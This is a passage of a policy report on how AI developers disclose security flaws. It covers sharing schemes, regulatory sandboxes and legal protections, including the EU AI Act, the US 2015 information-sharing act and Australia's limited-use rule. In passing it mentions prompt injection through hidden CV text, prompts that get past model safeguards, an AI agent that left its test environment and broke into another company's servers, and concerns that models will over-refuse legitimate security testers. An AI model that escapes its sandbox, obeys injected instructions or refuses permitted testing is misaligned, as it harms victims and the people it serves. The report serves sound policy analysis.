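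Some members of Congress want to go beyond voluntary agreements. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for mandatory federal safety standards and independent tests, including tests of whether models can escape their test environments, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

### Sharing among AI companies

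Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information with each other without government involvement. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. If one company finds a prompt that gets past its model's safeguards, the others can test it on their own models the same day.

This should make companies less reluctant to warn competitors, a problem Longpre and colleagues observed. Their evidence came from public reporting systems, so it does not show how much members tell each other in private, and the Forum has not published enough about its exchanges for outsiders to know. Companies outside the Forum, such as the triage assistant's developer, depend on what members or their model supplier choose to pass on.

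The Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. In its slides from the NIST workshop, it warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis and against assuming that requiring reports will create the ability to respond. The Forum is a trade association for companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an obvious interest in longer deadlines. Its second warning is harder to dismiss because Gold Eagle has so few analysts.

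Developers also make disclosures through channels that are not public. *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels* includes a headline from The Record, dated 2 December 2026, reporting that AI companies had told US agencies about recent discoveries in cryptography. The NSA now wants organisations to switch faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A weakness in widely used encryption would affect far more people than a typical software flaw, so a developer that found such a weakness might well call officials directly instead of filling in a form.

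### Federal proposals and state sandboxes

None of these federal schemes is a regulatory sandbox, but the AI Action Plan called for sandboxes in which regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would let companies test AI. The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let the White House's science office waive or change federal rules for AI companies for two years at a time. Companies would have to report incidents that harmed consumers. The bill gives CISA no specific role in admitting companies, testing their products or receiving these reports.

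Utah has run an AI sandbox, which it calls a learning laboratory, since 2024. A company can negotiate an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that relaxes certain rules or reduces penalties during a trial, normally for up to a year. The company must tell the office about any incident that harms consumers, breaches their privacy or involves unauthorised use of data. If the triage assistant exposed patients' records in Utah, its developer would have to report it. But testers who found the flaw before anybody was harmed would have no clear duty under this rule to report it. The law also doesn't require the office to send either kind of report to a cybersecurity agency.

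A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows a similar programme. The Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without certain state licences or other authorisations. Participants report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what users think of it.

The Texas department that runs the sandbox was also responsible for the state government's cybersecurity. In the same 2025 session that created the sandbox, however, legislators voted to move the cybersecurity work to a new agency, Texas Cyber Command. The sandbox law does not mention the Command, so a quarterly report describing a serious vulnerability could stay with the department, which no longer has the state's security specialists.

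Other states have focused on defence. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026 to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator has advised companies to consider whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. Neither is a regulatory sandbox, although California could buy security tools from AI developers through its programme.

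### Britain

Britain separates AI testing from cyber defence. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests models, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with attacks and advises organisations on security. The institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, sometimes with its American counterpart, but this testing depends on the companies' consent.

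The British government has also signed memoranda with individual developers. Its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI provides for an exchange of technical information with the institute. These memoranda are not binding, so a developer could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

The institute has returned detailed findings to developers. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, it sent the company more than a dozen reports. The work had little to do with cyber defence, but its method was similar to that of a security test. The testers looked for ways around a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again.

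In September 2025, the NCSC and the institute jointly considered how coordinated vulnerability disclosure could apply to this kind of weakness. They suggested that AI companies invite outsiders to report ways around safeguards, as software companies do with vulnerabilities, and sometimes pay for the reports. They also cautioned that a company needs to be able to handle the reports before it asks for them. The advice is sound for the clinic's AI assistant, whose developer could receive a new wording every day and would have to decide which ones revealed a new problem.

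The NCSC's part is otherwise mostly guidance. In 2023 it led the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA, and developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed. It is also one of the agencies behind CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which is for software makers in general. Neither document gives developers a confidential channel or sets out when the institute will pass a finding to the NCSC. A flaw in one company's model might concern only that company, but if the institute learned that a model could break into British power stations, the NCSC would need to know at once.

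In Britain, the regulators of particular industries run the regulatory sandboxes. The triage assistant's developer could apply to the AI Airlock, which the medicines regulator opened in 2024 for AI medical devices. A bank could test an AI system with the Financial Conduct Authority. The health service and the organisations that certify devices have helped with the Airlock, so clinical safety has received more attention than the needs of a national CSIRT.

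In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax selected rules for AI products in several industries. It asked whether the government or individual regulators should run the programme, and neither option put the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in charge. The final design could still require participants to report important vulnerabilities to the NCSC. Writing this requirement into the rules from the start would be easier than negotiating it with each regulator later.

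### Singapore

Singapore has a national testing programme for AI products, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and telecommunications, and the AI Verify Foundation started it in July 2025. It followed a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The programme covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection.

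The programme suits the triage assistant better than it suits a company that has trained a new general-purpose model, because the tests examine how an application works in a particular setting. Participants receive no exemptions from the law, so despite its name, the programme is closer to help with product testing than to the sandboxes in Utah and Texas.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore does not host the programme. It published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024 and has since extended them to AI agents. A specialist who found hidden instructions that worked on the triage assistant would give the result to the developer as part of the test. The developer could then report the flaw to SingCERT, the agency's response team, through the ordinary disclosure procedure, but the programme's published description does not make this step automatic.

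In October 2025, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced that the government was also working with Google to test AI agents. Officials who test an agent before using it in public services can learn about its weaknesses directly. As potential customers of Google, they have more influence over repairs than a CSIRT usually has.

### Japan

Under Japan's vulnerability reporting system, which dates from 2004, people who find software flaws report them to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and JPCERT/CC, a coordination centre for computer incidents, contacts the software's makers. An AI developer can use the system to report a flaw that its model finds in a Japanese accounting program, and JPCERT/CC contacts the developer if somebody reports a flaw in the developer's own app.

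JPCERT/CC also helped write the July 2026 guidance on disclosure programmes (NSA, 2026). Its involvement makes it easier for an American developer to know what a Japanese coordinator expects, but does not create a special arrangement for AI companies.

A 2025 law on active cyber defence goes further by providing for a council in which the government can share confidential threat information with infrastructure operators and technology suppliers, who must keep it secret. The government had until late November 2026 to bring these provisions into force. An AI company could qualify as a supplier, but the law was not written for AI developers, and there is no public evidence that any has joined the council.

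Japan's AI Safety Institute has a more direct link with a developer through a memorandum of cooperation it signed with Anthropic in October 2025 on ways to evaluate AI. The institute is part of IPA, which also receives vulnerability reports, so a security finding could reach the people who handle disclosure without passing between ministries. However, the memorandum does not oblige Anthropic to report individual flaws.

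### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Host | Voluntary or binding | Direction of flow | Link to a regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, US | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Voluntary | Finders to government, then to software makers and infrastructure operators | None |
| AI-ISAC, US (planned) | Department of Homeland Security to lead | Voluntary | Both ways between companies and government | None |
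| CAISI testing agreements, US | Commerce Department | Voluntary | Models to CAISI; findings to developers | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry association | Voluntary | Between member companies | None |
| Learning laboratory, Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Voluntary to join; incident reports then required | Participants to the office | Is a sandbox |
| AI sandbox, Texas | Department of Information Resources | Voluntary to join; quarterly reports then required | Participants to the department | Is a sandbox |
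| AI Security Institute, Britain | Technology department | Voluntary | Models to the institute; findings to developers | None |
| AI Growth Lab, Britain (proposed in 2025) | Government or regulators | Voluntary to join | Participants to the authority in charge | Would be a sandbox |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox, Singapore | Media and telecommunications regulator, with the AI Verify Foundation | Voluntary | Testers to participants | Supported testing without legal exemptions |
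| Vulnerability reporting, Japan | IPA and JPCERT/CC | Voluntary | Finders to software makers | None |
| Cyber defence council, Japan | National government | Voluntary to join; secrecy then required | Both ways between government and members | None |

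## Legal protection for developers who disclose

The bodies that run most of these schemes can't fine a developer, but they may pass its report to an authority that can. In an AI Act sandbox, the authority that receives the report may itself have the power to fine. People harmed by the weakness might also obtain the report and sue. Lawmakers can promise not to fine the developer, restrict what officials do with its report, keep the report out of public records, or block lawsuits over sharing it. A law may provide only some of these protections, so a developer should find out which ones it has before it sends anything.

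### Relief from fines in an AI Act sandbox

Article 57(12) of the AI Act bars authorities from fining a sandbox participant for infringing the Act if the participant observes the sandbox plan and terms of participation and follows the competent authority's guidance in good faith. The Digital Omnibus left this rule unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts shows. FARI describes this arrangement as flexibility through limited sanctions, since the Act does not expressly let authorities waive its requirements.

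These conditions give the developer a reason to be frank with the authority. Suppose the developer of the hiring program knows that hidden instructions in a CV can make the program reveal other people's applications. If the developer conceals this flaw, it will struggle to claim good faith later. After disclosing the flaw, it must still follow the authority's advice to keep its protection, for example by cutting the program's access to other applications if the authority advises that.

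The relief covers only administrative fines, so the authority can still order corrections or suspend the tests. If the AI Office opens its own sandbox, the same relief would apply there, but the Act treats periodic penalty payments separately from fines. The Office can impose these payments to make a company answer questions or correct a product, at up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day.

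Article 57(12) also doesn't specify whether the relief continues after the project ends. The natural reading is that it covers what the developer did during the project. If the developer then sells the hiring program with the flaw still in it, the sale could be a new infringement, and the sandbox records could prove that the developer knew about the flaw. For systems the AI Office supervises, the Office has five years from the infringement to act.

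A smaller problem is that the sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers", although the sentence before it mentions existing providers too. Someone might therefore argue that the relief doesn't cover a company that enters the sandbox to test a major change to a product it already sells. The argument is weak, because lawmakers had no obvious reason to treat these companies worse. The terms of participation can settle the point in advance, and according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, the Commission wants both sides to agree on them before the project starts.

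Participants also remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. If the triage assistant rates a patient with chest pain as a routine case during a live test, the patient can sue, even if the developer followed the plan. The EU's new Product Liability Directive strengthens such claims for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, doesn't require the victim to prove negligence, and lets courts order companies to hand over relevant evidence. A developer should get insurance before testing on real patients, and should expect that its internal security reports may be used in court.

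### When no cybersecurity agency takes part

The relief extends to fines under another EU or national law only if the authority responsible for that law was "actively involved" in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying with the law. The developer is therefore not protected from those fines if the authority attended every meeting but gave no advice, and probably not if it only answered a single email.

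If a cybersecurity agency stays out of the sandbox, the developer loses protection only under the laws that this agency enforces. For the triage assistant, there may be no such laws, since the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and NIS2 may not cover the developer. If NIS2 does apply, the agency could fine the developer for inadequate security measures regardless of what the AI authority has promised.

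The hiring program falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, which the market surveillance authority for the AI Act also enforces for high-risk AI products. If that authority runs the sandbox and advises on both laws, the developer has a good argument that the relief covers both, even if no cybersecurity agency takes part. However, Article 57(12) refers to "other competent authorities", which a strict reader could take to mean a second body. That reading would be strange, because advice from one authority would protect the developer less than the same advice from two. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by asking the authority to state in the plan which laws it is supervising.

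These protections do not cover companies outside a sandbox, so Article 57(12) did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic when they gave the AI Office documents about their incidents in the summer. Article 55 makes the incident reports of general-purpose model providers confidential, but does not stop the AI Office from using a report in a case against the company that sent it. For AI systems, the Act offers a milder incentive to disclose, because national authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company reported the infringement itself.

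### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the AI Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can cite these duties when it asks how an authority will store a working attack.

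Confidentiality does not stop an official who may lawfully read a report from acting on it. Article 78 even includes inspections, investigations and audits among the interests that confidentiality should protect. For systems that the AI Office supervises, Article 75d states that its rules on access to case files do not prevent the Office from disclosing and using information it needs to prove an infringement.

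The sandbox rules leave open whether the competent authority may warn a CSIRT. Under Article 78(4), confidentiality does not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, so an authority can't cite Article 78 as a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that endangers other hospitals. However, the paragraph only preserves powers that exist elsewhere. If national law gives the authority no power to contact the CSIRT, the simplest solution is for the developer to consent to that contact in the sandbox plan.

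A report may also concern another company. The triage developer might tell the AI Office that its supplier's model is unusually easy to manipulate, and the Office might open a case against the supplier. The supplier would then have a right to see the evidence. Under the European Commission's rules for these cases, officials should weigh the need to disclose each document against the harm disclosure could do to whoever submitted it. The triage developer depends on its supplier, so it should explain that harm when it submits the report, without waiting for the Commission to ask.

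### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 23 of NIS2, the act of notifying an incident does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. Under Article 30, a voluntary report does not create obligations the organisation would not otherwise have, although crimes can still be investigated. The Cyber Resilience Act contains similar rules for manufacturers and for people who report to CSIRTs voluntarily.

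These rules stop an authority from treating a report as an admission or as a reason to impose extra duties, but the authority can still learn from the report. If a hospital reports that criminals entered its network with a stolen password, the authority may ask why the hospital did not require two-factor authentication. Any fine would be for the missing security measure, for which the hospital was already liable, but the report would have drawn the authority's attention to it.

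The risk that a report will lead to enforcement is greater where the same body receives reports and enforces the rules, as ACN does in Italy. NIS2 does not require a barrier between the two functions. A Member State could create one by forbidding its inspectors to open a case because of a voluntary report, but few developers will know whether their country has done so unless the agency publishes its policy.

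### The American act of 2015

The United States goes further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress placed in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes a threat or vulnerability, or "defensive measures", such as a way to detect or block an attack. The protections are separate, and their conditions differ:

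- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving this information in accordance with the Act.
- **Antitrust.** Companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging it, or by helping each other to deal with a threat.
- **Public records.** Federal and state authorities must withhold it from people who request government records.
- **Trade secrets.** Sharing it with the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
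- **Regulation.** No federal, state or local authority may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules.

The first protection covers only the act of sharing information. If an AI developer gives the government the IP addresses of a customer who appears to be attacking a hospital, the customer can't sue the developer for sharing them, even if they turn out to be innocent. But if the developer reports that its own assistant leaked patients' records, the patients can still sue over the leak.

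The protection against lawsuits also depends on the channel. To qualify, a company that sends the information to the federal government electronically generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The main exceptions are follow-up messages about something already shared and messages from a regulated company to its own federal regulator. A company has a good case for protection if it reports through CISA's disclosure platform, and a weaker case if it emails CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The rules on public records and regulatory use don't have this channel requirement. The president can approve a second channel elsewhere in the government, but not in the Defense Department or the NSA.

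This makes it unclear whether the Act covers companies that participate in Gold Eagle, because the Treasury hosts the clearinghouse. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to check whether it does, and to look for protection in contract terms or government policies where it may not.

The Act lets officials use the information only for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes, including hacking. Prosecutors could therefore use a company's own report against it if its AI agent broke into someone else's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. They would normally have to prove that someone acted intentionally, which may be difficult when an agent left its test environment by accident. The company should still get legal advice before it files, but it shouldn't delay warning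 the victim.

### Whether AI weaknesses fit the 2015 Act

Congress wrote the Act before companies sold products based on large language models, and the Act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). But the Act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018) chapter, are broad. Congress moved several of them in 2022 without changing the relevant wording. A "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information.

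The table applies these definitions to findings an AI developer might want to share.

| Finding | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV makes the hiring program reveal other applications | Yes | It defeats a control that keeps applications confidential |
| A model finds a flaw in a free PDF component | Yes | It is an ordinary software vulnerability |
| A customer uses a model to attack a hospital | Yes | The records help to identify the attack and its methods |
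| A form of words makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful | The filter protects people, not a computer system or its data |
| A rival questions a model on a huge scale in order to copy it | Doubtful | The rival may only be breaking the terms of service |
| A new model can break into industrial controllers | Doubtful | Nobody has attacked anything, and the result may not identify a particular flaw |

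The last row is the most worrying, because sharing such a result would give power companies time to prepare. The developer can improve its legal position by reporting the flaws the model exploited and a way to detect the attack. Both fit the definitions much better than a general statement about the model's ability.

Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, is also harder to report with legal protection because the Act excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. If a rival used ordinary consumer accounts, the developer might have no protected "threat" to report. The developer would have a much stronger case if the rival used stolen accounts.

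Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the law's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the law would still benefit from new definitions for threats such as distillation. He wants Congress to renew the current text for a few years and update it during that time. Renewing first is sensible because the definitions have no effect once the law has expired.

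### Lapses and extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ran for ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November 2025, but it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026)). A spending law of 3 February 2026 renewed it until 30 September without substantive changes, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). EconoTimes reports that another law, on 2 September, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

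Another short extension is likely but not certain. On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

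Few politicians oppose the Act itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on the government pressuring social media companies. A long renewal looks more likely in 2027, because Democrats will take control of the Senate in January and Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, co-sponsored a bill to extend the Act for ten years.

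If the Act lapses, information that a company has already shared under it remains protected. Information shared after the lapse would not be protected, and a later renewal might not cover it retroactively. A developer with a confirmed flaw therefore has a reason to report it before the Act expires, while a company that exchanges information every day needs contracts that work without the Act. Daniel believes the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that have not shared information before, a group that includes many AI developers.

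The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 provides a partial substitute. It protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security, but a company must expressly request this protection. The government must keep the information out of public records and may not use it directly in a civil case if the company submitted it in good faith. A flaw in power station software could qualify, but a flaw in a hiring program probably would not. The law does not cover information that companies share only with each other.

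The White House can change how its own officials behave, but it can't restore expired legal protections. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that on 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies and find lawful ways to encourage voluntary sharing. A regulator could respond by promising not to penalise companies on the basis of information they share voluntarily, but that promise would not bind state authorities or stop private lawsuits.

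### Outside researchers

The 2015 Act also protects individuals who share information, but it does not cover the methods they used to find it. A researcher who enters a hospital's network without permission can still be prosecuted for hacking, even if the report is accurate and useful. So can an AI developer that lets its model search other companies' live systems without permission. Searching a downloaded copy of a free program carries much less legal risk.

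New state laws on AI don't fill this gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures, four of which had become law, in seven states. None of them punishes researchers or protects good-faith research done with the help of a leading AI model. Most require large developers to plan for catastrophic misuse, including cyberattacks. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for researchers, expects these requirements to make developers' models refuse more requests from legitimate testers. It acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

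Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so a test that the system's owner has approved falls outside the definition. Other states could easily copy this wording. Doing so would remove a legal excuse for refusing to help an approved tester, though it would not oblige a developer to help.

### Australia's limited-use rule

In November 2024, Australia adopted a rule to address the fear that a cybersecurity agency will pass a report to a regulator. The rule binds the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that also runs the national cyber security centre. A similar rule binds the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who organises the government's response to major incidents.

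When an organisation volunteers information about an incident, these bodies may use it for permitted purposes, such as helping that organisation and protecting others. They may not use it, or pass it on, to investigate or penalise the organisation for civil or regulatory breaches. The restriction still applies when another authority receives the information, and courts generally can't admit it as evidence against the organisation. Criminal investigations are among the exceptions.

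Suppose an attacker steals applicants' records from an Australian employer through its hiring software. The employer can give the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) the details on the first day, before its lawyers know whether it broke privacy law. The privacy regulator can't base a penalty case on what the employer told ASD. The regulator can still use its own powers to demand the employer's records, and the employer must still make any report the law requires. The government has therefore avoided calling the rule a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee against penalties.

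ASD's rule covers potential incidents as well as actual ones, so it can apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited. It fits less well when an AI developer reports flaws its model has found in somebody else's software, because the rule mainly protects the organisation that an incident affects. But in that case the developer usually has less to fear from a regulator than the software's maker does.

The table compares the protection available under each law.

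| Question | AI Act sandbox | NIS2 | US act of 2015 | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority fine the developer over the weakness? | Not under the AI Act, if the developer follows the plan and guidance | Yes, if the developer has breached NIS2 | Yes, but it generally can't use the report to do so | Yes, but it can't use the report to do so |
| Can people harmed by the weakness sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody can sue over the sharing | Yes, but the report is generally not admissible |
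| Can the public request the report? | Confidentiality rules apply | Depends on national law | No | Not from ASD |
| Does it expire? | No | No | On 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | No |

### Trade secrets, personal data and competition

A developer can lose trade secret protection for information if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep that information secret. Disclosure to an authority bound by Article 78 should not end the protection, and the 2015 Act expressly preserves it for information given to the US government. The developer should still mark the confidential parts, since an official may not recognise an unusual model design as valuable.

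Another company's secrets are harder to deal with, because the triage developer may have promised not to disclose how its supplier's model works, and a useful report may have to include those details. The 2015 Act does not override contracts between companies, so the developer should negotiate an exception for security reports when it buys access to the model. Without one, it can describe the attack and its effects and ask the supplier to provide the details of the model.

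Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data, such as existing patient records, to develop certain systems in the public interest. But they can't share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it, and they have to delete the data when the project ends. If a test on real records makes the triage assistant reveal a patient's history, the developer may be unable to send that output to the CSIRT, even though it may be the best evidence of the flaw. The developer should immediately repeat the attack with fictional records and send those results, which also show that the attack does not depend on one unusual patient.

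The American act similarly requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. For an AI service, this may mean cutting most of a conversation. If a medical assistant is hijacked, for example, the CSIRT needs the instruction that hijacked it but rarely the symptoms the patient described beforehand.

Competition law matters when rivals share information. AI companies are unlikely to harm competition by exchanging a prompt that defeats their safeguards, because each is only making its own product safer. The risk comes from what else they might discuss in the same meeting. If they agree to delay their next models until all of them have fixed the flaw, a competition authority could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if customers see it as a security measure. The 2015 Act's exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets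 or exchanging future business plans.

The EU has no general exemption from competition law like the American one. DORA allows banks to share threat information but requires them to follow competition law, which also applies under NIS2. Companies can keep the risk low by discussing only technical facts and deciding separately when to release their models. They can also send reports through a CSIRT or an ISAC, which can remove customer and product details.

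### Leaks from agencies

Legal protection does not help a developer much if a criminal steals the report. In January 2024, attackers used flaws in a commercial product to break into CISA's online tool for chemical plants, which held assessments of the plants' vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken the data.

Gold Eagle and ENISA's reporting platform hold material that is equally attractive to thieves. The Cyber Resilience Act gives ENISA a duty similar to the one in Article 78 of the AI Act, but neither law gives the reporting company a specific right to compensation if an authority fails in that duty. As with a sandbox application, a developer can withhold the working attack until somebody needs it. This slows the check a little, but the theft of a single database would do much less harm.

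The 2015 Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to pass indicators to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which increases the number of copies. Sharing this widely makes sense for the IP address of a server used in an attack, because each department can block it, but much less sense for an unrepaired flaw that only one software company can fix.

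### Agencies that might keep a vulnerability

Some of these recipients are intelligence agencies, which can use an unknown flaw to enter a foreign government's computers and lose that opportunity when the maker fixes it. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it in April 2017, after Microsoft had issued a patch. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, where many computers were still unpatched.

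The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, and published the rules in 2017. Officials from several departments weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public. Britain's GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, has published a similar process. Both favour disclosure in principle, but individual decisions are secret, so outsiders can't check how often the agencies follow that principle.

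The American rules apply to flaws that are not publicly known, and they count a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker knows about it. A developer should therefore be able to keep a flaw out of this process by telling the maker before or at the same time as the government. If the flaw is in the developer's own product, the developer is the maker, so the flaw already counts as publicly known. An agency could still exploit the flaw until users install the fix, but it could not prevent the fix by staying silent.

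The 2015 Act also limits how intelligence agencies may use indicators. They may use them for cybersecurity, which means protecting systems, so secretly using a reported flaw for ordinary espionage would be hard to justify. An agency might have a better argument for entering a terrorist's phone to prevent a specific attack, because the Act also allows officials to use indicators to respond to specific threats of death.

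Australia's rule is weaker on this point because, although it keeps regulators from using a report against the sender, it allows the report to be used for the work of intelligence agencies. That may satisfy a company that worries mainly about a fine, but a company that has found a serious flaw in a widely used phone may prefer to tell the phone's maker first.

While EU lawmakers were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter in October 2023 that early reports of unpatched flaws would attract both attackers and intelligence services. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes. The adopted Act lets CSIRTs delay the distribution of sensitive reports, but it does not contain such a ban. In China, an extreme case, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the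 industry ministry within 48 hours since 2021, and researchers have traced how the country's main intelligence service can obtain this information.

### The objection that protection shields negligence

There are good reasons not to give complete immunity to every developer who discloses security flaws. A company could ignore security for years, disclose its flaws just before a regulator finds them, and demand protection. Competitors who paid for proper testing would gain nothing from it. Regulators might also learn that a product is dangerous and be unable to act.

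Most of the laws above avoid that outcome because they protect the report or the cooperation but leave responsibility for the weakness largely intact. An Australian regulator can still prove its case with the company's own records. American patients can still sue over a leak. In an AI Act sandbox, the authority gives up fines but can stop a dangerous test, and the developer remains liable for any harm. Fining a developer for a flaw that it disclosed and fixed before anyone was hurt would do little to protect the public and could discourage other developers from disclosing.

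Even under a limited-use rule, a regulator that has read a company's report knows what to ask for and can then obtain the same facts by formal request. The company will suspect this but may be unable to prove it. If the law excluded everything the regulator might have learned indirectly, a negligent company could send the agency all its files and claim that each one was protected. The better safeguard is to keep enforcement staff from seeing voluntary reports, which is easier when the CSIRT and the regulator are separate bodies.

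Conditions on legal protection can deal with the worst abuses, and American aviation has used them for decades. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI developers could require them to report a flaw soon after confirming it, repair it or limit the damage, and help the people affected. A company would lose protection if it had hidden the flaw or ignored earlier warnings about it.

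The EU already has part of such a rule in Article 57(12), but it covers only the few companies inside a sandbox. If a developer outside a sandbox finds the same flaw, reports it the same day and fixes it within a week, it has only the weaker protection of NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. Extending conditional relief to prompt voluntary reports would remove that difference without limiting the authorities' power to order a repair. The relief should not cover a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product, even if it has told a CSIRT.

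## Evidence on whether sharing schemes and sandboxes work

Wider relief from fines would make it cheaper for developers to report flaws, but they might still gain little from reports that mostly help others. Economists have studied this incentive problem since the early 2000s, and the US government has run an automated information-sharing programme since 2016. Researchers know much less about whether regulatory sandboxes produce useful security information, because most sandbox studies concern finance and do not measure this.

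### Why companies keep useful information to themselves

Suppose a developer finds a weakness that ten other companies' products share. Telling them would cost the developer 5, counting staff time, lawyers and the risk of a fine or a leak. The developer would gain 2, perhaps because the others would help it find a fix, and each of the ten would gain 1. The total gain of 12 is well above the cost, but the developer would lose 3 overall, so it doesn't tell them.

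If legal protection cuts the developer's cost to 1, the developer gains 1 by sharing and would now choose to share. A payment of more than 3 would have the same effect. Neither measure improves the report itself. A well-protected developer may still report a weakness that turns out to be a false alarm, and if each recipient spends 0.5 on checking it, the recipients lose 5 in total.

Companies may keep quiet even when disclosure carries no risk of a fine or a leak, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed with a model of two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. More spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount, whether or not the other firm also suffers one. When a firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending protects the other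 firm too. Firm A therefore chooses its spending *x*ₐ to minimise

*P*(*x*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ*x*ᵦ) × *L*ₐ + *x*ₐ,

where *P* is the probability of a breach at Firm A, *L*ₐ is the loss from it, *x*ᵦ is Firm B's spending and *θ*ᵦ is the proportion of its security information that Firm B shares.

If somebody can enforce a sharing agreement, both firms' total costs fall. In one of the paper's examples, Firm A would spend 10 on security without sharing and Firm B would spend 8. If Firm A shares a quarter of its information and Firm B shares half, the paper's equations give spending of about 6.9 for Firm A and 6.3 for Firm B, and both firms are exactly as safe as before. The best result for the two together would be for Firm A to spend 6.4 and Firm B 8.5, but Firm B has no reason to spend more when much of the benefit goes to Firm A. In other examples, sharing makes a firm safer, or slightly less safe because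 the firm cuts its own spending so much.

The firms would not keep to the agreement if they could choose how much to share. If Firm A stops sharing, Firm B has to spend 8 again, and because Firm B still shares half of its information, Firm A can cut its own spending from 6.9 to 6. Firm B has the same incentive to stop. If both stop sharing, they return to spending 10 and 8. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms left to themselves would share nothing.

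They propose that the sharing organisation charge each member for the other members' losses and pay that member a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. The organisation would have to know what a breach would cost each member and how far spending reduces the risk, which no CSIRT knows about the companies it serves.

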